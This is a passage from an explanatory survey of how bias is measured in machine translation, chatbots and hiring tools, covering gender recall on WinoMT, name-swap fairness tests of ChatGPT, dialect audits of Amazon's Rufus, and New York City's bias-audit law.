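By F1, both systems seem slightly better for women, but their recall is 13 and 16 points higher for men. The discrepancy comes from the ambiguous words, which TowerInstruct made masculine 215 times and feminine 35 times. This bias toward masculine forms lowers its masculine precision, and therefore its masculine F1.

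These recalls are low mainly because Italian often leaves out the pronoun or uses a form that shows no gender, and such cases count as misses. When the translation of a feminine reference did show a gender, TowerInstruct got it right in 104 of 112 cases and mBART in 88 of 113. For masculine references, the two systems together gave the wrong gender only twice.

Evaluators should therefore report recall for each gender, preferably split by stereotype, along with the number of sentences in each cell. It also helps to report how many translations showed no gender. Precision measures something different, so it should have its own column.

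### Recall in newer translation models

Manna and colleagues compare recall by gender across six systems that translated WinoMT, which has nearly equal numbers of men and women, into Italian. Three are *decoder-only* models, the design behind most current language models, which translate by continuing a prompt. The other three are *encoder-decoder* systems, which have a separate component for processing the source sentence. The last column shows how often a system got both versions of a sentence right, one with "he" and one with "she".

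| | Masculine recall | Feminine recall | Gap | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT (encoder-decoder) | 70.1% | 20.6% | 49.5 points | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 (encoder-decoder) | 79.6% | 41.8% | 37.8 points | 30.2% |
| mBART (encoder-decoder) | 83.2% | 46.5% | 36.7 points | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 (decoder-only) | 80.8% | 23.3% | 57.5 points | 13.1% |
| TowerBase (decoder-only) | 78.4% | 22.6% | 55.8 points | 12.3% |
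| TowerInstruct (decoder-only) | 72.9% | 52.0% | 20.9 points | 36.7% |

TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, including translations, and this training hardly changed the gap. TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions, and its gap is less than half as large. Most of the reduction comes from a 29-point rise in feminine recall, but masculine recall also fell by 5.5 points. mBART has a wider gap than TowerInstruct but gets both versions right slightly more often, so the two measures can rank systems differently.

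The overall accuracies in the study match these recalls only if all 240 neutral sentences count as errors. A system that gave every man and woman the right gender would then score at most 93.8%. Recall by gender also avoids this problem.

The three decoder-only models have 7 billion parameters each and descend from a model released in 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Manna and colleagues also show two ChatGPT translations from September 2025, in which it made a housekeeper feminine despite "he" and a farmer masculine despite "she". Because these examples were selected, they show that the error still occurred but not how often.

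### Human-written pairs and whole-sentence quality

WinoMT's pairs differ only in a pronoun, but natural sentences often need more changes to switch gender. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) uses English sentences from Wikipedia that professional linguists rewrote by hand. In one, "dour nuns" who taught a girl became "dour monks" who taught a boy. Each sentence refers to people of only one gender and contains no first names. Professional translators put the originals into eight languages, then edited those translations to fit the rewritten sentences, so the two translations differ only where gender requires it. The main test set has 600 passages, half feminine and half masculine, and includes both versions of each.

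To grade a translation, the program lists the words that appear only in the reference for the *other* gender:

wrong-gender words = words in the other gender's reference − words in the correct reference

A translation counts as wrong if it contains any of these words. A pair counts as right only if both translations pass, so a system can't score well by always choosing the same gender. But the rule misses errors that use a synonym absent from the reference, and it passes a translation that omits the person altogether.

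Scores for whole sentences wouldn't catch many gender errors either. The common BLEU score measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. If a 20-word Spanish translation is perfect except that it has "el doctor" instead of "la doctora", 18 of its words still match. A system can therefore earn a good average score while getting many women's gender wrong. Among the systems Kocmi and colleagues tested, BLEU had a correlation of 0.66 with gender accuracy. It also correlated weakly and positively with ΔS, so systems with higher BLEU scores tended to be slightly more stereotypical.

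A system can also get the gender right in both versions of a sentence but translate the rest less accurately in one of them. Currey and colleagues give the example "We had to repair our relationship because I wanted my mother back". One system's German translation meant "because I took care of my mother". When "mother" was changed to "father", the translation meant "because I wanted my father", which is closer to the original. Both translations have the right gender, so a test of gender accuracy alone would show no difference.

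Across three commercial systems and eight languages, BLEU was on average 9.6 points higher for the masculine versions. Because wrong gender forms lower BLEU, this gap reflects both gender errors and other errors. But a German speaker who examined sentences with especially large differences found real differences in quality in parts of the sentences unrelated to gender.

Translating into a language without grammatical gender removes most of that ambiguity. Basque has no masculine or feminine nouns and no gendered pronouns. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and had 15 systems translate them into Basque. Most differences in quality were small, with some favouring men and others women. Five of the 60 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance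 alone would produce about three. Of those five, the three from Spanish favoured men and the two from English favoured women.

### Speakers, and the people they talk about

Tests of speech translation can group results by the gender of the speaker or of the person mentioned. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) tested both in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*. They compared translation quality for male and female speakers on FLEURS, a set of recordings balanced by speaker sex where possible. For nearly all systems, the gap was between −2.4% and 0.9%. One speech model, OWSM, translated men's speech clearly better, with gaps of 8.5% and 9.6%.

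For the people mentioned, they used WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT. Here the gaps ranged from −4.2% to 65.8%. The text model had far more influence than the speech recogniser. Each of three text models translated the output of four recognisers, with these results:

| Text model | Gap across the four recognisers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 25.2% to 26.5% |
| Aya | 17.7% to 19.0% |
| Tower+ | −4.2% to −3.1% |

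These figures aren't values of ΔG, because Papi and colleagues divide the difference by the masculine score:

relative gap = 100 × (masculine F1 − feminine F1) / masculine F1

If the F1 scores are 40 and 20, ΔG is 20 but the relative gap is 50%. Like a small ΔG, a small relative gap can hide a larger difference in recall. On a test set split evenly between men and women, recalls of 70% for men and 82% for women give a relative gap of about −4% if every error produces the other gender. Tower+ may therefore favour women by more than its score shows.

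### When the sentence leaves gender open

A sentence such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair" doesn't specify the mechanic's gender, so evaluators have no gold label for calculating recall. They can still measure which gender a system uses more often. Manna and colleagues replaced every "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they". Among the Italian translations with a recognisable gender, 85.3% of Llama 2's and 75.2% of TowerInstruct's were masculine.

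This counts one translation per sentence. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, instead drew 128 translations of each sentence at random from the model. They argue that an unbiased model's translations should vary more when the gender is open than when a pronoun settles it. To measure variation, they calculate an *entropy*:

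surprisal of a translation = −log(its average similarity to the sampled translations)

entropy = average surprisal

They then compare each sentence's versions with "he" or "she" to its version with "they":

relative entropy = (entropy with "he" or "she" − entropy with "they") / average of the two

A negative value is the desired result. All six models for Spanish and French had positive values, from 0.08 to 0.20. Five of the six for Ukrainian and Russian had negative values, from −0.08 to −0.25, although they translated less well and got the gender wrong more often when a pronoun settled it. A model that scores high on ordinary WinoMT sentences therefore doesn't necessarily treat the genders evenly when the sentence leaves gender open.

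Entropy measures how much the translations vary but not which gender they favour. For the word "mechanic", one debiased Ukrainian model produced only feminine forms, even when the pronoun was "they". The method correctly counts this as bias, but an evaluator has to read the translations or count the gendered forms to learn its direction.

Murillo and colleagues use the real workforce as the standard instead. They translated WinoMT into Basque, which removed the pronouns' gender and left 1,827 distinct sentences. They had the systems translate these into Spanish and French, and compared the share of feminine forms for each occupation with employment statistics from the Basque Country. GPT-5 had the highest correlation for Spanish, at 0.49, but all the systems overused the masculine. Correlation doesn't capture this overuse, because it shows only whether occupations with more women get more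 feminine forms. A system that used feminine forms for 5% of mechanics and 20% of nurses could still have a high correlation.

The overuse score is the masculine share in the translations divided by the share of men in the workforce, minus 1. Housekeepers have by far the highest score in Spanish, 23.4, followed by tailors with 12.4. But only 3.5% of housekeepers and 7.3% of tailors in the workforce statistics are men, so these scores mean that about 85% of housekeepers and 98% of tailors are translated with masculine forms. Tailors are translated as masculine more often, but their score is only about half as high because the share of men among tailors is about twice that among housekeepers.

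## Dialogue: comparing replies to different users

A request such as "Write a fairytale" has no right answer to use as a gold label, so evaluators score each chatbot reply and compare the average scores for different groups of users. The score can be a quality rating from 1 to 5, or a yes-or-no judgement of whether the reply is offensive, refuses the request or relies on a stereotype. A quality rating works like a performance measure, with a grader's opinion in place of the gold label. A refusal rate is a prediction measure, because it counts refusals whether or not they were justified.

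Evaluators also have to decide whose group they are comparing. If Lakisha asks a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, the reply may depend on Lakisha's name, Emily's name or both. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness to the user, here Lakisha, "first-person fairness". Most earlier research looked at fairness to people a system judges, such as job applicants.

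### Two early chatbots

Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, ran one of the first large tests of this kind. They trained two chatbots on about 2.5 million short Twitter exchanges: a *generative* model, which writes its reply word by word, and a *retrieval* model, which picks a reply from 500,000 existing ones. They then built 300,000 counterfactual pairs from other Twitter messages by swapping words such as "he" and "she" or "dad" and "mom". For race, they built another set of pairs by replacing standard English words with words they considered African-American English, such as "da" for "the".

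They compared the replies on four measures:

- *diversity*, the number of different words and word pairs divided by the total number of words
- *politeness*, the share of replies that a classifier labels offensive
- *sentiment*, the shares of replies that another program rates as strongly positive or strongly negative
- *attribute words*, such as words about careers and families, or pleasant and unpleasant words

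| Replies to messages with | Generative, male words | Generative, female words | Retrieval, male words | Retrieval, female words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.19% | 0.19% | 3.18% | 2.42% |
| Offensive | 36.8% | 40.1% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Positive | 2.62% | 2.53% | 11.68% | 10.88% |
| Negative | 0.71% | 1.15% | 1.86% | 1.96% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | 137.8 | 146.6 |

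| Replies to messages in | Generative, standard | Generative, African-American | Retrieval, standard | Retrieval, African-American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.23% | 0.22% | 4.93% | 4.30% |
| Offensive | 26.1% | 27.1% | 12.4% | 16.4% |
| Positive | 2.51% | 2.06% | 10.70% | 9.67% |
| Negative | 0.39% | 0.47% | 1.38% | 1.54% |
| Pleasant words per 1,000 replies | 122.6 | 104.3 | 284.3 | 233.8 |
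| Unpleasant words per 1,000 replies | 80.8 | 134.0 | 123.1 | 171.0 |

Liu and colleagues did not test the differences in diversity for significance. All the other differences were significant except the one in the generative model's career words. With 300,000 pairs, though, even a difference of 0.09 points in positive replies was significant (p = 0.028). They report differences as percentages of the first group's value, so a gap of less than half a percentage point in the generative model's negative replies appears as 61%.

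They conclude that the chatbots are ruder to women, but their gender pairs don't show this. In one pair, the two messages describe someone with "a really cute laugh" and differ only in using "he" or "she". This changes the gender of the person described, but a man or a woman could have written either message. The race pairs do change how the user seems to write, but only by replacing listed words and phrases ("very good" becomes "supafly"), so they may not resemble what speakers of the dialect would write.

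The choice of messages affected the rate of offensive replies more than the swapped words did. The generative model's replies were offensive for 36.8% of messages with male words but only 26.1% of the standard English messages in the race set. This 10.7-point difference is more than three times the gap between male and female words.

The diversity measure also depends on the size of the test set. If a chatbot uses the same 1,000 words with everyone, the number of distinct words is 10% of the total in a 10,000-word sample but only 1% in a 100,000-word sample. A group with fewer messages would therefore seem to get more diverse replies. Liu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving each group the same number of messages.

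Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training the generative model to treat paired words as nearly the same. The gender gaps in offensiveness, sentiment and attribute words fell to zero. But 23% of the replies to each gender were still offensive, and they warn that the method may make replies less diverse.

### The same request under different names

Both chatbots are long obsolete, and people now use chatbots for far more than small talk. Eloundou and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, tested six of the company's models on real requests to ChatGPT:

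1. They took the first message from each conversation. They couldn't replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.
2. They removed the few messages that revealed the user's name, gender or race.
3. They gave the model a user name, for example by adding "My name is Ashley" to the user's stored profile, and generated a reply. They repeated this with two random names from each group.
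4. They replaced the name with a placeholder wherever it appeared in a reply, and set refusals aside to compare separately.
5. They had another model, GPT-4o, grade the replies.

The gender comparison used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names in American birth records since 1960. Another 320 names represented women and men from four racial or ethnic groups.

GPT-4o rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies to 100,000 random requests, scoring them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and politeness. The rating differences between female and male names were all below 0.1%, and the largest difference between racial groups was 0.15%. None was statistically significant.

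Two replies can be equally good but still follow a stereotype. One user asked a chatbot for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot suggests education projects to Ashley and engineering projects to Anthony, both may get a useful list, but the difference fits a gender stereotype.

A single such pair could be due to chance. If the chatbot chose education half the time for everyone, 25% of pairs would give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and 25% would do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

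net stereotype rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of pairs with the stereotype reversed

The net rate in this example is zero. In the actual results, the reversed rate was only about a tenth of the stereotyped rate across tasks, a difference that chance alone can't explain.

For random requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in each model. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other five models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks the researchers examined. Rates for race were mostly lower than for gender. Travel was an exception, largely because the models were slightly inclined to suggest restaurants that matched the ethnicity of the user's name.

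OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a public summary of the study, puts the overall rate at around 0.1% and says older models reached about 1% in some domains. A domain combines several tasks, so its average can be well below the rate for its worst task. The summary also says under 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. That percentage excludes requests where the name made no difference, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.1%.

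The result also depends on how the chatbot learns the name. Stereotype rates for GPT-4o mini were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from the profile.

### When groups ask for different things

An evaluator could skip the name swaps and compare the replies that real women and men received. But groups use chatbots for different purposes, so a raw comparison combines how the chatbot treats them with what they ask about. The refusal rates below are invented:

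| | Share of requests about health | Refused, health | Refused, other | Refused, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 10% | 1% | 4.6% |
| Men | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Men, if the chatbot treats them worse | 20% | 14% | 2% | 4.4% |

In the first two rows, women get more refusals overall only because they ask more about health. In the last row, the chatbot refuses men more often on both topics, but men's overall refusal rate is still lower than women's, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. Average satisfaction ratings have the same problem if some topics are harder to answer well.

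Comparing refusals within each topic, or reweighting the groups to the same mix of topics, helps if the topics are narrow enough. Within "health", one group could still ask mostly about pregnancy and another mostly about sports injuries. Classifying requests is also difficult. The 66 tasks that Eloundou and colleagues defined covered only about 30% of the 11.4 million messages they sorted.

Outside researchers usually can't make these corrections, because they don't know who the users are or what they ask. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that companies disclose whom their models serve, or at least release enough information for others to study how development choices affect fairness.

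Swapping names solves the topic problem, because every request appears under both groups' names. The average still depends on which requests the evaluator uses. The requests in the OpenAI study were in English and came from paying subscribers in late 2023 and early 2024, so tasks that were rare among these subscribers have little effect on the average.

A name swap measures only the response to a name, and ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. Because the test holds the subject, spelling and dialect constant, it can't detect the effects of what different groups write about or how they write, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

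### Changing the dialect or the stated background

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested how dialect affects replies from Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They took example questions that Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean, and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in African-American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made more informal versions of every question by removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, then adding typos. This gave 720 prompts, divided evenly among the five dialects and standard English.

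The researchers entered every prompt by hand and checked whether Rufus answered correctly and whether its replies showed signs of uncertainty, such as requests for clarification. Many of the questions have right answers, such as whether a particular jacket is machine washable, so they could check those answers against the product page.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African-American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the original prompts. It was also unsure significantly more often when the prompts were in Indian or Singaporean English. Typos made both problems worse.

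One cause was a missing verb. African-American and Singaporean English often leave out "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus incorrectly answered 25 of 36 questions (69%) about a specific product when the verb was missing, and 6 of 108 (6%) when it was present. It usually searched for other products instead of answering. The 36 prompts include the same questions at different levels of formality, so they aren't fully independent, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

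The gap in practice depends on how often each group writes such sentences. With these two error rates, a group that leaves out the verb in 5% of its product questions would have an error rate about 3 percentage points higher than a group that never does. At 30%, the gap would be 19 points. A test that only swaps names would not detect this fault.

The rewriting program changed prompts much more for some dialects than for others. Its source lists 19 pervasive features for Appalachian English but only one for Chicano English, so many "Chicano" prompts were identical to the originals. The lack of a significant gap for Chicano English is therefore weak evidence that Rufus serves its speakers equally well. The program also changes mainly grammar, not vocabulary. Harvey and colleagues consider prompts from real speakers the best option and caution that generated text can reveal bias against a dialect's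 written form but not against the people who speak it.

Human-written pairs can differ in more than dialect. Harvey and colleagues examined a popular set in which crowdworkers had rewritten African-American English tweets in standard English. As instructed, the workers corrected punctuation and removed emoticons, which made the tweets more formal. Some also removed swear words, against instructions. Over 10% of the originals contained more swear words than their rewrites. A model that responds worse to the originals may be reacting to the swearing.

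Another approach is to state the user's background outright. Eloundou and colleagues compared replies to profiles such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." with replies to "I live in Canada." alone, on 12 tasks. Stereotype ratings were highest for the female profile, but lower than in the comparison of female and male names. The profiles for people with hearing or visual impairments had low ratings on most tasks, but higher ones for career advice. The visual impairment profile also had a high rating when users asked for creative prompts, which often describe images to generate.

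A user's stated background can also affect accuracy. Eloundou and colleagues cite an experiment by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), who put a description of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered less accurately when the description suggested limited English or little education. The questions have known correct answers, so this gap doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. But few users describe themselves this way, so the experiment may not show how large the gap is in ordinary use.

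### Checking the grader

Harvey and colleagues could grade 720 replies themselves, but hundreds of thousands are too many for people to read. A model can grade that many, but it may introduce its own biases. When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which reply had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often still did after they swapped the groups. They therefore hid which group had received which reply and asked GPT-4o which assignment of the replies to the groups, if any, would be a harmful stereotype.

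The grader also tended to give one answer regardless of which reply came first. To correct for this, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and used the lower of the two probabilities. If it gave a stereotype a 90% probability in one order and 30% in the other, the pair counted as 30%.

They then compared GPT-4o's stereotype ratings with people's. For each comparison, they chose about 50 pairs of replies that spanned the range of GPT-4o's ratings, and had 40 people judge every pair. They also tried models from other companies as graders. The table shows the correlation between each grader's ratings and the average human rating.

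| Names compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o's ratings agree well with people's for gender but poorly for Hispanic and White names, so the low rates it found for racial stereotypes are less certain than those for gender. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that other graders weren't substantially better, but for Hispanic names, the correlation between Llama's ratings and people's was twice GPT-4o's. That comparison used only 43 pairs, so it needs repeating with more.

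Some disagreements between people and the grader, GPT-4o, suggest why it might overstate stereotypes. When the request was for a short biography of someone who loves books, the reply to Kimberly used "she" and the reply to James used "he". On a scale where 1 is a clear harmful stereotype, GPT-4o rated this pair 0.94 and people rated it 0.10. Stories contain many such pronouns, which may partly explain why story writing had the highest rates.

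The sample is less informative about stereotypes that GPT-4o missed. In ordinary use, GPT-4o rates almost every pair as harmless. If it missed a stereotype in one pair in 1,000, the true rate could be twice the reported 0.1%. To check this, people would have to read a random sample of the pairs it called harmless. Even if they found no stereotypes in 3,000 pairs, the 95% upper limit on the share of such pairs containing one would still be about 0.1%.

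These human checks covered stereotypes and two features of style, but not the nine quality criteria. The finding that quality was equal therefore depends on GPT-4o detecting the differences that matter to users. It might miss a factual error that it would make itself, especially since it was grading a smaller model from the same company.

*Reward models* score replies while a language model is in training, and the language model learns to produce replies that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models discourage replying in African-American English to messages written in it. A language model trained this way may avoid the dialect, and a grader with the same bias would score its replies highly. Some users may welcome a reply in their dialect and others may find it inauthentic, so evaluators should include speakers of the dialect among the human raters and check whether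 the grader's errors differ between groups.

### Small averages and large gaps

The quality comparison combined all 100,000 requests, so the average could have hidden a serious problem with one kind of request. If the average rating is 4.5 out of 5, a difference of 0.1% is 0.0045 points. If women's replies were a full point worse for one kind of request that makes up 0.4% of the total, and equally good for everything else, the overall difference would be only 0.004 points. The sample would contain about 400 such requests, enough to reveal the gap if someone examined them separately.

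Evaluators should report results by task and test extra examples of rare but important requests. Eloundou and colleagues did this when measuring stereotypes, with up to 20,000 requests per task. An overall average would have hidden GPT-3.5 Turbo's stereotype rate for stories, which was at least 20 times higher.

OpenAI still used a version of the name test in its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6. The user gives a name and then makes a request, and GPT-4o compares the replies to female and male names. The test has over 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o mini's replies to them had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the measured rate by ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

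Testing difficult requests makes rare stereotypes easier to find, but dividing by ten assumes that these requests are equally unrepresentative for every model. A newer model might handle the requests that GPT-4o mini failed on and produce stereotypes on others. Some requests may also have been selected only because GPT-4o mini happened to give unusually stereotyped replies when OpenAI chose them, so the same model would score better on them in a second test. The scores can be used to compare two newer models on these requests, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often stereotypes occur in everyday use.

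## Hiring tools: selection rates and who is in the pool

An employer that screens CVs with software rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job. Without gold labels for them, nobody can calculate a TPR. But the employer does know who applied and who advanced, so American regulators compare selection rates, which measure independence and ignore qualifications. They usually express the comparison as an *impact ratio*:

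impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact* on a race, sex or ethnic group. This *four-fifths rule* is a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants unusual.

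Because the rule uses a ratio, it is stricter on selective tools. A tool that accepts 95% of men and 80% of women passes with a ratio of 0.84, while one that accepts 10% of men and 7% of women fails with a ratio of 0.70.

### The same tool in different pools

Suppose a tool accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whether they are men or women. In the test pool, 50% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified.

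| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and accepted | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 50 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |

The impact ratio is 0.69, well below the four-fifths threshold, although the tool has the same true positive rate and false positive rate for both groups. If half the women were qualified, as half the men are, both selection rates would be 45% and the ratio would be 1.

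In the original pool, a tool that never made a mistake would have an even lower ratio, 0.60.

A ratio of 1 can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men are qualified. The tool treats men as before but accepts only 60% of qualified women and 5% of unqualified women. Both selection rates are 38%, so the audit shows no disparity, even though a qualified woman is twice as likely as a qualified man to be rejected.

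Recruiting can also change the ratio. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, half of each group is qualified, and the original tool accepts 90 men and 45 women. The employer then advertises more widely and attracts another 100 women, 10 of them qualified. The tool now accepts 62 women instead of 45, but their selection rate falls from 45% to 31%, and the ratio drops from 1 to 0.69. The EEOC's exception for special recruiting covers cases like this.

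### Who counts as qualified

Even when the pool seems to explain the gap in selection rates, the tool can still be biased, because the labels that describe the pool may be wrong. Suppose half the women in the first example are qualified, just like the men, but the label "qualified" comes from past recruiters who overlooked two in five of the qualified women, and the tool has learned to copy them. Out of every 100 women, 50 are qualified and the recruiters recognised 30. The tool accepts 24 of those 30 and 2 of the 20 they overlooked. Its real TPR for women is therefore 52%, against 80% for men if the men's labels are right. The measured error rates are still equal, and rebalancing the test pool by the recruiters' labels would hide the problem by raising the ratio of selection rates to 1.

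The US Supreme Court took up a related problem in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), long before CV software. According to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. But the Supreme Court ruled against the requirements because both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

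If the gold label were "has a diploma", a diploma requirement would have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% for every group. All of the disparity in selection rates would come from who had diplomas, and the employer would still have to explain why the job needed one.

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, now sets out three steps:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
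2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

How much the pool's make-up matters depends on how one reads these steps. The Office of Legal Counsel reads them narrowly, arguing that the law should penalise only disparities that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, because a broader reading pushes employers towards racial quotas. It wants plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity, and it would accept almost any rational business reason as a defence. Under this reading, an employer with the tool in the first example could argue that the disparity came from the pool. Under a broader reading, in line with *Griggs*, the employer would first have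 to show that whatever its tool treats as "qualified" matters for the job.

The Office of Legal Counsel also concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional, although they were still in effect at the time. The law firm Ogletree reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, with a final rule projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would not change Title VII, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. In one such case, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

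### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to cases where an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

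If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The calculations leave out people whose category is unknown, but the summary has to give their number. The rule doesn't set a minimum ratio, so under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This makes the result depend on how many people of each group are in the pool. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100 and women's from 0 to 80:

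| Pool | Median | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% men | 58 | 52.5% | 27.5% | 0.52 |
| Half men, half women | 50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.60 |
| 90% women | 42 | 72.5% | 47.5% | 0.66 |

The median may also be far from the employer's actual cut-off. In the evenly split pool, an employer that interviews the top 10% needs a cut-off of 84. No woman scores above 80, so the ratio for interviews would be zero, even though the published ratio would be 0.60.

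The audit must normally use *historical data*, which come from real use of the tool by one or more employers. An employer can rely on other employers' data only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. *Test data*, meaning any other data, are allowed if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. The summary must then explain why historical data weren't used and describe how the auditor obtained the test data. It doesn't have to show that the groups in the test data are equally qualified, so an auditor could honestly report either 0.69 or 1 for the tool in the first example.

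Using historical data avoids the need to invent applicants, but pooling the data across employers can produce Simpson's paradox. Suppose one employer's version of a tool accepts 80% of men and 60% of women, and another's accepts 20% of men and 15% of women. At both employers, the selection rate for women is 0.75 times the rate for men. If the first employer contributes 200 men and 800 women, and the second contributes 800 men and 200 women, the pooled selection rates are 32% for men and 51% for women, and the audit would show a disadvantage for men.

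An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of DCWP's examples, the tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women among about 2,600 applicants. Their impact ratio is 0.789, just under four-fifths, and one more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. Even if they had had the same chance of selection as White men, who had the highest selection rate, the tool would have selected seven or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. Excluding such a noisy ratio is understandable, but Native American men and Native Americans as a whole are also below 2% in this example, so the audit could omit every impact ratio for Native Americans.

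The auditor still has to justify the exclusion and publish the category's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. A larger problem is that the threshold is a share of the total, while the effect of chance on a selection rate depends on the number of people in the category. In DCWP's other example, which has 168 applicants, categories of four people are included, but with a million applicants an auditor could exclude a category of 19,000.

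### Compliance, and laws elsewhere

Employers have had little reason to fear enforcement. The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCWP had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to a summary from 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised improvements.

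An audit may be missing because the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its recruiters don't give the score enough weight for the law to apply, or is ignoring the law. Employers with low ratios also have the most reason not to publish them. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

The nearest federal equivalent is in the Uniform Guidelines, which require employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex and the main racial and ethnic groups. The guidelines cover interviews and written tests as well as software. Unlike the New York audit, they start with the hiring process as a whole. If it shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually don't examine its parts, so a CV filter with a ratio of 0.69 could escape attention if later interviews made up the difference. The EEOC has proposed to end these record-keeping requirements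 too. It has already removed guidance from 2023 that encouraged employers to test AI tools for adverse impact, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

States and cities are moving the other way, and Ogletree reports that a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of hiring tools. Some laws on AI in hiring don't involve comparing groups, such as Maryland's, which requires applicants' consent before an employer uses facial recognition in an interview. Illinois comes closer to a selection-rate test. Employers there that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who are and aren't selected. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and provides for conformity assessments and monitoring, a broader duty than publishing an impact ratio.

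### Experiments that change only the name

*Paired-CV experiments* isolate the effect of a name by comparing counterfactual pairs, the same CV under different names. Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In the best-known experiment, by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.67.

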